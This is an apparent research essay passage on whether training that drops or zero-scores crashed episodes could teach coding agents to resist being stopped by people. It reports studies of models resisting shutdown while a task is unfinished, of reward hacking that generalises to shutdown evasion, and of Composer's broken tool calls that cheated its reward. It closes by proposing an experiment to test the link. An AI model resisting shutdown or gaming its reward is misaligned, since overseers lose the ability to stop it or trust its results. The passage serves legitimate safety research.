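Li and colleagues then changed the filter to allow episodes that took a long time to generate, provided the updated model still gives their text a similar probability. In experiments with a code tool, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 47.9% with the new filter, 45.8% with the simple one, which favours easy problems, and 29.2% without a filter.

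The evidence for *T1* shows selection, but not a learned preference for short episodes. The programs in the pizza task are better evidence of learning, because the agent's solutions changed during training. A cut-off that worked the same way throughout could make every batch look faster, but wouldn't by itself explain why running times kept falling.

Cursor discarded Composer's broken calls, so they would not have appeared in the data that reached the trainer. To detect such behaviour, a team has to count faults in all the episodes it starts, including those it later drops. It can also run saved versions of the model on the same tasks and let every episode finish, so that any consistent change between versions comes from the model.

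### Whether avoidance extends to stops by people

A crash and a deliberate stop can look the same to an agent, since both may cut its connection to the sandbox. An agent that has learned to avoid crashes might therefore also try to avoid being stopped by a person. The agent in the off-switch gridworld learned to prevent interruptions, but those interruptions were part of its training. A coding agent that has only experienced crashes would have to generalize from crashes to deliberate stops.

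No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test this. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) found in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* that some advanced models resist shutdown while a task is unfinished. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, the researchers think the most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning taught some models to put finishing tasks first. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes the behaviour to unclear instructions. Neither explanation involves how trainers handled crashed episodes.

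Two other findings are just as indirect. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) reports that training can make language models less inclined to influence when they are shut down. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues found that a model trained on harmless ways of cheating its reward also became more likely to evade shutdown. Composer's broken calls also cheated the reward, but Taylor and colleagues didn't study tool faults, and Cursor doesn't report any change in how Composer responds to being stopped.

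The theory also predicts that agents' responses to interruptions would depend on how their trainers handled crashes. If habits learned from crashes carried over to interruptions by people, an agent whose trainer scored crashes as zero would tend to resist being stopped. An agent whose trainer dropped crashed episodes might resist being stopped during a promising attempt but welcome it during a failing one.

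In a direct test, researchers would train copies of one model on the same tasks with the same faults, changing only how the trainer treats the faulted episodes, and train another copy without faults. None of the copies would encounter a person stopping them during training. The researchers would then compare how all the copies respond when a person does stop them, both when their work is going well and when it is going badly.
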